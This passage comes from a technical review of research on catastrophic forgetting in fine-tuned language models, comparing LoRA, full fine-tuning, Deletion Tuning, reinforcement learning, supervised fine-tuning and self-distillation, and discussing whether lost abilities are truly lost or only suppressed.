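Muon instead limits how much a change in the weights can stretch any input vector, so evenly spread inputs carry no extra penalty. Liu and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that an optimiser from the same family as the one used in pretraining gives close to the least forgetting for a given gain. They assume that the weights move only a little, that the pretraining gradient is zero and that the inputs have an idealised form. The theorem makes the experimental result more plausible but doesn't establish it for large models.

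The account also suggests a reason for LoRA's weaker results. LoRA can use AdamW too, but AdamW then limits the changes to the entries of A and B. The product of A and B changes W in a way that AdamW would not have if applied to W directly, so switching to LoRA in effect also changes the optimiser.

### New directions in the weight matrices

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the structure of the weights that the two methods produce. Any matrix can be written as a sum of parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a strength called a singular value. The researchers looked for strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that didn't resemble any direction in the original, which they call intruder dimensions.

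Full fine-tuning produced almost none among the ten strongest directions in each matrix, while LoRA produced many. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced them at ranks as high as 256, although they had disappeared at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics. Biderman and colleagues had trained the Llama-2 models, so the lower forgetting with LoRA in those models doesn't independently confirm the 2024 result. LoRA also forgot less in RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text that was fine-tuned on six tasks, even though both methods reached about the same task accuracy.

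That advantage depended on the learning rate. On one of the tasks, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning did. To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

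Weakening a similarly strong direction from pretraining instead of an intruder increased forgetting. This control is imperfect because weakening an intruder mostly undoes part of the fine-tuning, while weakening an original direction damages the model further. A better control would remove an equally large part of the LoRA update that isn't an intruder.

Results also conflict when a model learns several tasks in succession. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task, and found that performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the reverse for BERT, a similar model, with average forgetting of 19.9% for full fine-tuning and 0.6% for LoRA. But full fine-tuning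 finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so it would have been the better choice for a developer who wanted one model for all the tasks.

### Deleting weights

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, train a model only by choosing which weights to set to zero. Their method, Deletion Tuning, works on one matrix in each layer's feed-forward block. Every weight in that matrix gets a trainable score, which determines a multiplier between 0 and 1. Training gradually pushes the multipliers towards 0 or 1, and at the end each weight either keeps its original value or becomes zero.

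A test of whether Deletion Tuning could match full fine-tuning under SFT used Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, trained separately on each of 14 exam subjects from MMLU-Pro and 23 difficult reasoning tasks from BBEH. With the larger model, Deletion Tuning averaged 22.3% on the exam subjects and full fine-tuning averaged 21.2%, while both averaged 11.4% on the reasoning tasks. With the smaller model, Deletion Tuning scored higher on the exam subjects but averaged 5.7% on the reasoning tasks, compared with 8.4% for full fine-tuning. These runs measured only the new tasks, so they provide no evidence about forgetting under SFT.

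The evidence on forgetting comes from reinforcement learning on GSM8K, in which Deletion Tuning set less than 0.05% of all weights to zero. Lu and colleagues tracked the average score on six general tests for Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. With Deletion Tuning, the average stayed within a point of its starting value. Full fine-tuning lowered it by 1.3 to 3.1 points, and the worst of the other methods lowered it by 5.4.

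The 8-billion-weight model gives the cleanest comparison because the two methods scored almost the same on GSM8K, with 83.6% for Deletion Tuning and 83.2% for full fine-tuning. In the smallest model, Deletion Tuning also learned less, scoring 54.4% against 60.5%. A lower learning rate might have reduced forgetting in full fine-tuning without reducing what the model learned. Halving the rate left the 8-billion-weight model's GSM8K score at 83.2%, but Lu and colleagues don't report the general scores for that run.

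### The number of weights and the size of the change

Lu and colleagues also trained a randomly chosen 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning removes. This caused more forgetting, so they conclude, convincingly, that changing few weights doesn't explain why their method retains capabilities. Their suggestion that deletion itself protects the model is less certain, because the random method used a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate for full fine-tuning.

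AdamW's first update moves every trained weight by about the learning rate. In this setting, the random method therefore moves only one weight in 2,000, but moves it a thousand times as far as full fine-tuning does, so the whole step is about 22 times as long (√(1,000²/2,000)).

Deletion Tuning can't move a weight further than to zero. It also starts by favouring the deletion of weights whose size, multiplied by the typical size of their input, is small. This product is how much deleting the weight changes the layer's output, so the initial deletions hardly affect the output. Lu and colleagues calculate it on prompts from the new task rather than pretraining text, but the method may still preserve old abilities because its changes have little effect, whether or not they are deletions.

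Other experiments support the view that the number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much a model forgets. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with rank-16 LoRA when teaching Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to questions it had got wrong. Across four sets of questions, the model learned 549 answers and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA. The experiment used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, so it doesn't show the best trade-off between learning and forgetting that each method can reach. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found similar forgetting with both methods, and suggests that LoRA helps less when a model can already do much of the new task.

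LoRA often causes less forgetting than similar methods. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), it had the lowest average forgetting of six methods in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, LoRA caused the most forgetting, and the selected LoRA runs included one with an unusually high learning rate.

Which weights a method changes may matter more. Sparse memory fine-tuning adds a large table of trainable entries to the model and updates only the few that the current examples use most. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that a 1.3-billion-weight model learned about as much this way as with full fine-tuning or LoRA and forgot less, even when all three used AdamW. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) had less clear results. General scores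 stayed within about a point of the starting model's, but accuracy on medical questions rose by only 2.5 points, less than with the other two methods.

The effect of step size is better supported, since raising the learning rate increased forgetting under both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Learning rate isn't the only influence, because Liu and colleagues' optimisers differed even when each could use its best learning rates. The router company could reasonably choose LoRA to save memory. If its main concern is forgetting, it should try several learning rates with each method and compare models that answer help-desk questions equally well.

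## Supervised fine-tuning compared with training on the model's own outputs

In full fine-tuning and LoRA, the model usually learns from fixed answers that people or other models wrote. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, and several groups have found that it causes much less forgetting. Some attribute the difference to where the answers come from. Others have found that much of the difference disappears when supervised fine-tuning uses gentler settings.

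InstructGPT's test scores fell further under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, which might seem to suggest the opposite, but its reward came from a second model that scored the quality of its answers. The newer experiments use tasks with answers that a program can check, and most use an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the program gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Some versions rescale these weights. If all eight are correct, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

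### A frontier for each method

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For SFT, they used worked mathematics answers from DeepSeek R1 and chemistry answers from GPT-4o, both much stronger models. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

They trained dozens of models from a grid that allows 80 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of epochs for SFT, and 10 combinations for reinforcement learning. They then drew a frontier for each method, measuring retention by the average of six general benchmarks.

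The general average hardly changed as the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but it fell with SFT. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of general ability. On the other two tasks, the model trained with SFT kept some general ability at moderate accuracy but lost it quickly as accuracy approached its maximum. The SFT trade-off on chemistry looked the same in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

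The researchers also compared how the models represented random paragraphs from Wikipedia. They used a similarity score that is 1 when each paragraph keeps the same close neighbours as in the starting model. At similar accuracy on the new task, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

Rounding explains one apparent difference between the methods, which is that reinforcement learning seemed to change only a small share of the weights. The 16-bit format erased many of its small updates. With 32-bit weights, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed just as well.

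### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to find out what determines forgetting, which took many more training runs than were practical with language models. They therefore trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. The network answered with one of the ten digits, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting by its accuracy on that task.

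KL(starting‖new), the divergence from the starting model's predictions to the fine-tuned model's, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting especially well across about 500 runs and checkpoints for each method. A quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the same curve fitted reinforcement learning and SFT with two different sets of labels. KL in the other direction had an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

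In the language models, the R² was 0.71. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They call the relationship an empirical law, and it is useful in practice because a developer can measure KL on the new task without knowing which old abilities to test.

KL could predict forgetting this well without causing it, so they ran a further test on the digits. For each image, they calculated which distribution over correct labels was closest to the network's starting predictions, then sampled SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels gave a better trade-off than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this setting, then, the labels mattered more than the training algorithm.

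However, the label sets differed unusually sharply. In pretraining, each even image had received a random even label, so the network had learned to spread its probability across all five. The ideal labels preserved most of that spread. One of the ordinary SFT sets labelled every even image 0, so the network had to stop producing four answers it had been trained to produce. The researchers didn't construct ideal labels for the language models.

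### Why the model's own answers keep it close

Shenfeld and colleagues use a projection argument to explain why the KL is smaller under reinforcement learning. Suppose the starting model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that A and B are both correct. Many new distributions would give only correct answers, and the table shows how far three of them are from the starting distribution.

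| New distribution | A | B | C | KL(new‖starting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the correct samples | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Train on A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.511 |
| Train on B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.204 |

Keeping only the correct samples means sampling from the starting model and discarding every C. This removes 10% of the probability and scales up the rest equally, so A remains twice as likely as B. The KL divergence is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105. Their lemma proves that no other distribution with only correct answers is closer to the starting model. SFT on a dataset in which the teacher always writes B produces a model that is just as accurate but much further from the starting model.

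The empirical law uses the opposite direction, KL(starting‖new). This is infinite for all three distributions in the table, because each gives zero probability to C, which the starting model sometimes produced. A real model never gives an output a probability of exactly zero. If C keeps a probability of 0.001 and A and B split the rest two to one, KL(starting‖new) is 0.37. If A also falls to 0.001 and B takes the rest, it is 3.94. For any fixed probability of C, the two-to-one split also gives the lowest KL in this direction, so the argument still holds.

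The paper then proves that policy gradient, the basic method behind GRPO, converges to the closest correct distribution. The proof assumes that each round of training fits the retained samples almost exactly, and that the model belongs to a mathematically convenient family. The paper acknowledges that neural networks generally don't belong to this family.

The first assumption matters even with three answers. If small policy-gradient steps adjust the three logits directly, A's logit rises twice as fast as B's at first, because the model samples A twice as often. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A is at about 79% and B at 20%. KL(new‖starting) is then 0.114, compared with a minimum of 0.071 for that level of accuracy. With further training, B would slowly disappear. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that, without a KL penalty, the model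 eventually uses only the valid reasoning methods it favoured most at the start. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to stay fairly close to the starting model but doesn't generally find the closest solution.

Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. To separate this from the use of the model's own outputs, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

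- GRPO uses the model's own correct and wrong answers.
- 1–0 Reinforce uses only the model's own correct answers, which amounts to SFT on fresh samples that pass the check.
- SFT uses correct answers from another model.
- SimPO trains the model to prefer another model's correct answers to its wrong ones.

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, the two methods that used the model's own answers, forgot less and reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. Learning from wrong answers therefore did not explain the reduced forgetting, at least on this task.

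### Tests of the KL law on other models

The law fits other experiments less well. Chen and colleagues measured KL(starting‖new) for two small models, each trained on three tasks with three methods. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The methods that caused the most forgetting generally had a larger KL than GRPO, and *GFT* (2026) reports the same ranking in another set of experiments. But within SFT, a larger KL often did not come with more forgetting. On MMLU, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on one set of answers produced a KL of 3.0 and lowered its general ability by 14.0 points, while training it on another set produced a KL of 9.2 and lowered it by 11.9 points.

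KL divergence predicts the loss of general capabilities less well when the comparison is across tasks. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO on Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The KL divergence was 70.6, yet the average score for general capabilities rose by 0.6 points. SFT on MMLU, using answers from the starting model, produced a smaller KL divergence of 39.3, but the average fell by 34.6 points.

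Part of the explanation may be that KL(starting‖new) also increases when the model stops making mistakes. In the example with three answers, reducing C from 0.1 to 0.001 adds 0.46 to the KL, although the model loses nothing useful. A model that initially gets most Countdown problems wrong has to change its outputs a lot to get them right. This contribution should be similar for methods that reach the same accuracy on one task, so KL may still help to compare them.

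*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the law on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. On one dataset, a larger KL correlated moderately with more forgetting. On another, it often correlated with less forgetting. Each correlation rests on only six runs, so the results don't refute the law, but they do cast doubt on using it as a precise predictor.

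KL gives a firmer guarantee if researchers measure it on the old tasks. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for scores between 0 and 1, the average change in score can't exceed the average of √(2 × KL(new‖starting)) over the test prompts. If the KL is 0.02 on every prompt, the score can change by at most 0.2, or 20 points. This is only an upper limit, so a large KL doesn't have to mean a large loss. The model may just have changed how it words its correct answers. Measuring KL only on the new task is more convenient, but the theorem then doesn't limit how much scores on the old tasks can change.

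This distinction also affects how to read a study of a model's internal structure. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on scientific questions, then looked for the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that its answers depended on. They replaced each head's activity with its activity on an altered question to find a small set of heads, which they call a circuit, that together change the answer.

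The starting model's circuit contained 297 heads. About 52% of them remained in the circuit after SFT, compared with about 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. The researchers conclude that circuit preservation may explain retention better than KL divergence does.

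But they measured KL on the retention tests, while the law concerns KL on the new task, so the result doesn't directly contradict the law. Reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. If the model after reinforcement learning kept more of its general capabilities, reinforcement learning must have restored some of what SFT had damaged.

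The overlap figures also need a baseline. The SFT circuit covered 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would contain, on average, 46% of the original circuit, not far below the reported 52%. Running the search twice on the same model would show how much of the difference between the circuits comes from the search itself. Results from one 3-billion-parameter model on one task are weak evidence for a general mechanism.

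### How fresh the answers need to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, then tested it on the other two and on mathematics and safety. SFT used correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. When the 8-billion-weight Llama was trained on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering that average.

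They then removed parts of GRPO to see which ones mattered. Without the KL penalty, the trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less but generally still forgot little. These results agree with the four-way comparison in *RL's Razor* and leave training on the model's own answers as the most likely explanation for the reduced forgetting.

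However, the model still forgot a great deal when trained on answers it had generated before training began. In their Self-SFT method, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and used them as fixed targets for two epochs. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points with its own answers, more than the 28.9 it lost with the larger model's.

Self-SFT produced a KL of 39.3 for this model, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. This is hard to reconcile with the projection argument, under which SFT on correct samples from the starting model should leave it near its starting point, because those samples follow the closest correct distribution. Training must have moved the model well past that distribution. The model may have memorised the sampled answers, and the learning rate of 0.0001 was high. Chen and colleagues found that a rate of 0.00001 reduced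 forgetting but also reduced the gain on the new task, even after ten epochs.

When two Qwen models generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT on those answers matched or exceeded the approximate accuracy of training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than GRPO, which needs new answers at every step. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

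However, the refreshed answers differ from Self-SFT's in two ways. They come from the current model, and the model doesn't train on the same text twice. Sampling new answers from the starting model for every epoch would separate these effects. If that also prevented forgetting, repetition would be the main cause.

Training a model on its own outputs does not prevent forgetting when the target behaviour is far enough from what the model already does. In the researchers' simulation with bell curves, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as they increased this distance.

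### Learning from demonstrations in the model's own words

Reinforcement learning isn't always an option. The router company, for example, has thousands of good replies but no program that can score a new one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) for such cases in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*.

SDFT uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student's prompt contains only the customer's message, and the student generates a reply to it. The teacher's prompt also contains the staff reply, as an example, and an instruction to answer in its own way. At each token of the student's reply, the program calculates the teacher's probabilities for the next token and moves the student's towards them. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher changes slowly during training.

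This addresses two weaknesses of the ordinary SFT loss. The student learns to continue from its own partial outputs, and the target can give credit to several good wordings.

The paper presents the loss as KL(student‖teacher), the direction associated with reinforcement learning, but in practice the researchers used KL(teacher‖student) at each token because it worked better. SFT uses the same direction, with the data in place of the teacher's distribution, so the direction of KL can't be what protects the model's general capabilities. The more likely explanation is that the student trains on text it generated itself.

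For the method to work, the teacher has to be accurate and close to the starting model. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% when it acted as the teacher and could see a demonstration. That is a weak test by itself, because the demonstration contains the answer, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. These figures show that the teacher is close to the starting model, but they don't measure the student after training.

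In their main demonstration, the researchers trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in succession. With SDFT, the model learned each task and maintained its performance on the earlier ones, whereas with SFT, its performance on each task dropped once training on the next began. A theoretical paper, *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), finds little difference between the two methods in learning a single task, so the main reason to choose SDFT is that it better preserves what the model has already learned.

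### SFT with gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues reran several of these comparisons in November 2026, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size. In the tool-use experiment described earlier, the gentler run (learning rate 0.00001, batch size 16) scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the harsher run (0.00005 and 64) but kept 9.27 points more general ability. Most of the harsher run's damage was to generated answers. Instruction following fell from 73.3% to 40.1% in that run, but only to 69.9% in the gentler one. An SDFT run that matched the harsher run's tool-use score kept slightly more general ability than either SFT run.

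They also trained on chemistry and then tool use, as the SDFT researchers had. Reducing the learning rate and batch size in the second stage was enough for SFT to learn both tasks and keep its chemistry and general scores about as well as SDFT did.

The experiments in *Retaining by Doing* had similar results. In the table, a loss is a fall in the average score on five other tests, and a negative loss is an improvement. All figures are in percentage points.

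| Model and new task | SFT as in the original | Gentler SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | gain 9.3, loss 33.0 | gain 12.1, loss −0.6 | gain 12.0, loss 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | gain 22.6, loss 25.9 | gain 18.2, loss 1.6 | gain 21.4, loss 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | gain 4.3, loss 24.0 | gain 6.2, loss 2.7 | gain 8.7, loss 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | gain 26.3, loss 20.8 | gain 24.6, loss 3.9 | gain 21.6, loss 0.3 |

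Gentler settings removed at least 81% of the forgetting in every row, and on MMLU the models also learned more. This is strong evidence that training on another model's answers doesn't by itself cause losses of 20 or 30 points. But on MMLU, the smaller model still did clearly better with GRPO, learning more and forgetting less. Joshi and colleagues also used a single GRPO configuration in each row, so tuning its settings might improve its results.

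The learning rate used in the original experiments is somewhat uncertain. *Retaining by Doing* gives a rate of 0.000005 for its larger models, but the released training script uses 0.00005 for the 8-billion-weight Llama. Joshi and colleagues followed the script and saw forgetting similar to the published results. At 0.000005 (second row), the drop was only 1.6 points, so the script is probably the more accurate record.

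Their fullest comparison is between SFT and SDFT, using Qwen2.5-7B and nine categories of general ability. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT and twice as many for SDFT, and chose the run with the highest sum of gain and retention.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | SDFT gain | SDFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
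| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were close on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was better on both measures for the bar-exam questions, which test legal reasoning. Training on these questions lowered the model's mathematics score by about 19 points with SFT and 2 with SDFT, while instruction following fell by about 23 points with either method. When the general loss was limited to 3 points, the largest gain in the bar-exam score was 7.3 points with SFT and 18.5 with SDFT.

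The bar-exam result is the best evidence in these experiments that SFT can have a disadvantage even after careful tuning, but it comes from only one task. Many of the test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the score partly measures recall. Each run also lasted only two epochs. On chemistry, a third epoch at a low learning rate brought modest gains but didn't match the best results at higher rates.

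As the learning rate rose, SDFT also went from mild to severe forgetting over a wider range of learning rates than SFT did. But choosing SDFT's settings by the bar-exam score alone would have raised that score by 0.1 points and lowered general ability by another 3.1 points. SDFT also takes about 1.9 times as much computing to train as SFT, because the student model has to write replies.

Developers can't easily tell from a training run whether the model is forgetting catastrophically. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and several measures of how far the weights had moved, and none clearly separated runs with catastrophic forgetting from those without it. KL divergence on the new task would be a natural measure to try next.

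A developer therefore has to test old abilities, but may not need to test all of them. Testing only general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine categories. The researchers also suggest starting with small batches and searching for the highest learning rate that lowers general ability by at most 2 points. This search took four SFT runs instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam the settings it found had a combined score for gain and retention 2.7 points below the best.

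### The settings that *RL's Razor* had already tried

Overly aggressive SFT settings probably don't explain the results in *RL's Razor*. Its grid included the gentle tool-use setting, a learning rate of 0.00001 with batches of 16. The paper also tried far more settings for SFT than for reinforcement learning, and it compared whole frontiers rather than single runs.

The two papers conflict most directly on chemistry. Joshi and colleagues' best SFT run used a learning rate of 0.00003, batches of 16 and two epochs, all within the grid that *RL's Razor* searched. Qwen2.5-7B gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost 1.4 on general ability. *RL's Razor* reports that a model of the same size, trained on the same set of questions, reached high accuracy only with substantial forgetting. Since both papers tried such settings, something else probably explains the difference, perhaps the demonstrations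 or the way they scored general ability. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, even when they chose settings only for the new task, and they don't know why.

*RL's Razor* found the largest gap in mathematics, and Joshi and colleagues didn't rerun that experiment. The SFT data for it were long explanations by DeepSeek R1, which probably contain many tokens to which a 3-billion-parameter model assigns low probability. Lin and colleagues' analysis suggests that such data need lower learning rates, and they had good results at 0.000001, a tenth of the lowest rate in the *RL's Razor* grid. Rofin and colleagues also found that lower rates did less damage at the same training loss. A sweep down to 0.000001, with enough updates for the model to learn the task, would show how much of the gap in mathematics is due to the source of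 the answers.

### Which answers the data contain

Two sets of answers can affect a model differently even when both are correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple classifier that can express each answer in several equivalent ways. SFT teaches the classifier to copy the teacher's preferred wording, while reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally.

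Suppose the correct answer to a question from an earlier task is "no", and the classifier gives each of three ways of saying no a probability of 17%. It gives three ways of saying yes 40%, 5% and 4%, because the teacher on a later task strongly favoured the first of these. "No" has the higher total, at 51%, but a classifier that outputs its most probable token will answer yes. The teacher's style causes this error even though the teacher's own answers were all correct.

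The proof covers a limited period of training, and it requires a classifier that starts with perfect accuracy and no preference among wordings. Real language models have such preferences, and reinforcement learning can strengthen them, as it did for A over B in the earlier example. Sampling from the model, instead of always taking the top token, would also weaken the effect. The result supports the claim that style can cause forgetting more strongly than the claim that reinforcement learning avoids it.

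Cheng and colleagues found signs that forgetting depends on how well the teacher matches the student. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. The Qwen student also showed broad forgetting, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on one set of hard science questions. The teacher was from the same family as the Qwen student, and its reasoning was probably more similar to that student's own.

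Reinforcement learning also caused forgetting on some tasks in these experiments, and the two models often changed in opposite directions after training on the same problems. Cheng and colleagues explain this with a model that first chooses a method of reasoning and then carries it out. Suppose methods A and B both work in mathematics. Reinforcement learning keeps both, while SFT on demonstrations of B keeps only B, so a programming task that needs A suffers only under SFT. If the task instead needs method C, which fails in mathematics, both kinds of training can suppress C.

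Their comparison used one learning rate for each method, and the SFT rate, 0.00005, was 50 times the reinforcement learning rate. Joshi and colleagues' tool-use model lost more than 10 points of general ability when trained at the same SFT rate. The difference between the two SFT students is more informative because both used that rate, although one started from a raw pretrained model and the other from an instruction-tuned one.

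SFT and training on the model's own outputs can differ in the amount of data as well as its source. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning in their setup used eight answers to each question, while a typical SFT dataset contained one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one answer per question did worse, but SFT with about 138,000 answers, enough to match the total for reinforcement learning, did about as well. SFT on a mixture of answers, 90% from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, did better still.

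This recipe still depends on reinforcement learning, because most of the answers came from a model already trained with it. About 98,000 of the answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain useful steps, but the model may also learn from them a consistent way of presenting an answer.

The format of the models' answers clearly affected some of the scores. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the starting model scored 9.2% and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%. SFT on one answer per question from Qwen3-14B lowered the score to 1.1%. Random guessing would score far higher than that, so the model must usually have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read.

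## Probing and recovery tests: is the ability lost or suppressed?

Hou and colleagues' model scored 1.1% on a ten-option test after SFT, but its weights may still hold the information needed to answer many of the questions. A benchmark score can fall because the ability is lost, meaning the fine-tuned weights no longer hold the information behind it, or because the ability is suppressed, meaning the weights still hold that information but the model doesn't use it on the test questions.

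Researchers have four main ways to tell these apart:

- ask again with a different prompt
- train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the missing information from the model's internal activity
- retrain the model briefly and see how much comes back
- edit the weights or the internal activity, without further training

If a recovery test restores the ability, the ability was suppressed rather than lost, as long as the test didn't supply the missing information itself. For example, retraining on French can teach the model French again, and an edit that uses the original weights can copy an ability back in.

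### Inferring the wrong task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) that fine-tuning can shift which task a model infers from its prompt. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, build on this idea. If θ stands for the task, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

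p(y | x) = Σ p(θ | x) × p(y | θ, x)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model might infer. Suppose the router company's model solves 90% of algebra questions when it treats them as algebra and none when it treats them as help-desk messages. If the share it treats as algebra falls from 95% to 30%, its accuracy falls from about 86% to 27%, although it is as good at algebra as before.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues needed a way to change which task a model infers. They gave the model several solved examples of a task and recorded the average output of each attention head. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which usually made the model answer wrongly, and put back one head's average output at a time. The ten heads that did most to raise the probability of the right answer were taken to carry the task, and the sum of their average outputs is the task's "function vector".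 (Rojas Nunez and colleagues found their circuits with a similar kind of replacement.)

Researchers fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights on sequences of language tasks, mostly using LoRA. While each fine-tuned model answered questions from HellaSwag, a common-sense test, they added the original model's function vector for that test to the activations in one layer. In one set of runs, this raised the score by an average of 7.3 points. They reported the result from the best of five layers, so the figure is probably a little high.

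Subtracting the function vector of the newly learned task also helped, in one case raising the HellaSwag score from 39.5 to 49.1. I find this more convincing, because the subtracted vector came from the fine-tuned model, so the edit added nothing from the original model. Jiang and colleagues conclude that forgetting comes mainly from activating the wrong function, and that the old functions survive. Their edits support this for the ability they restored, but any ability they didn't restore could be suppressed or lost.

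Some abilities returned without any attempt to restore them. When Llama-2-7B learned a series of writing tasks, its score for counting objects fell to 67% of its starting value after the second task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. A rebound that large is hard to explain if the second task had erased the skill, although the later tasks may have taught the model something useful for counting.

### Facts that survive a collapse in accuracy

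Real benchmarks make it hard to rule out relearning, because a model may learn missing facts from the data used to test for recovery. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city.

In one experiment, a model was trained from scratch on statements about 100,000 people, then taught to answer questions about them. When it was then fine-tuned on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates, even though both sets asked for the same kinds of facts.

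At many points in training, the researchers trained the current model for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy on the second half was nearly 100% after the first 150 updates on the new people, and still 96% at the end. Learning one invented person's birthday doesn't help the model work out another's, so it must have kept the facts throughout.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task. A product would fit their results better than a sum, since the score fell to 10% with almost all the knowledge intact. The recovery also took a fair amount of training, since half of the old questions would be about 300,000, with six facts per person and one question per fact.

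They trace the collapse to early updates in the layers nearest the input. Freezing the lowest layers raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99%. More than half of the old answers were still wrong, so changes in those layers explain only part of the collapse.

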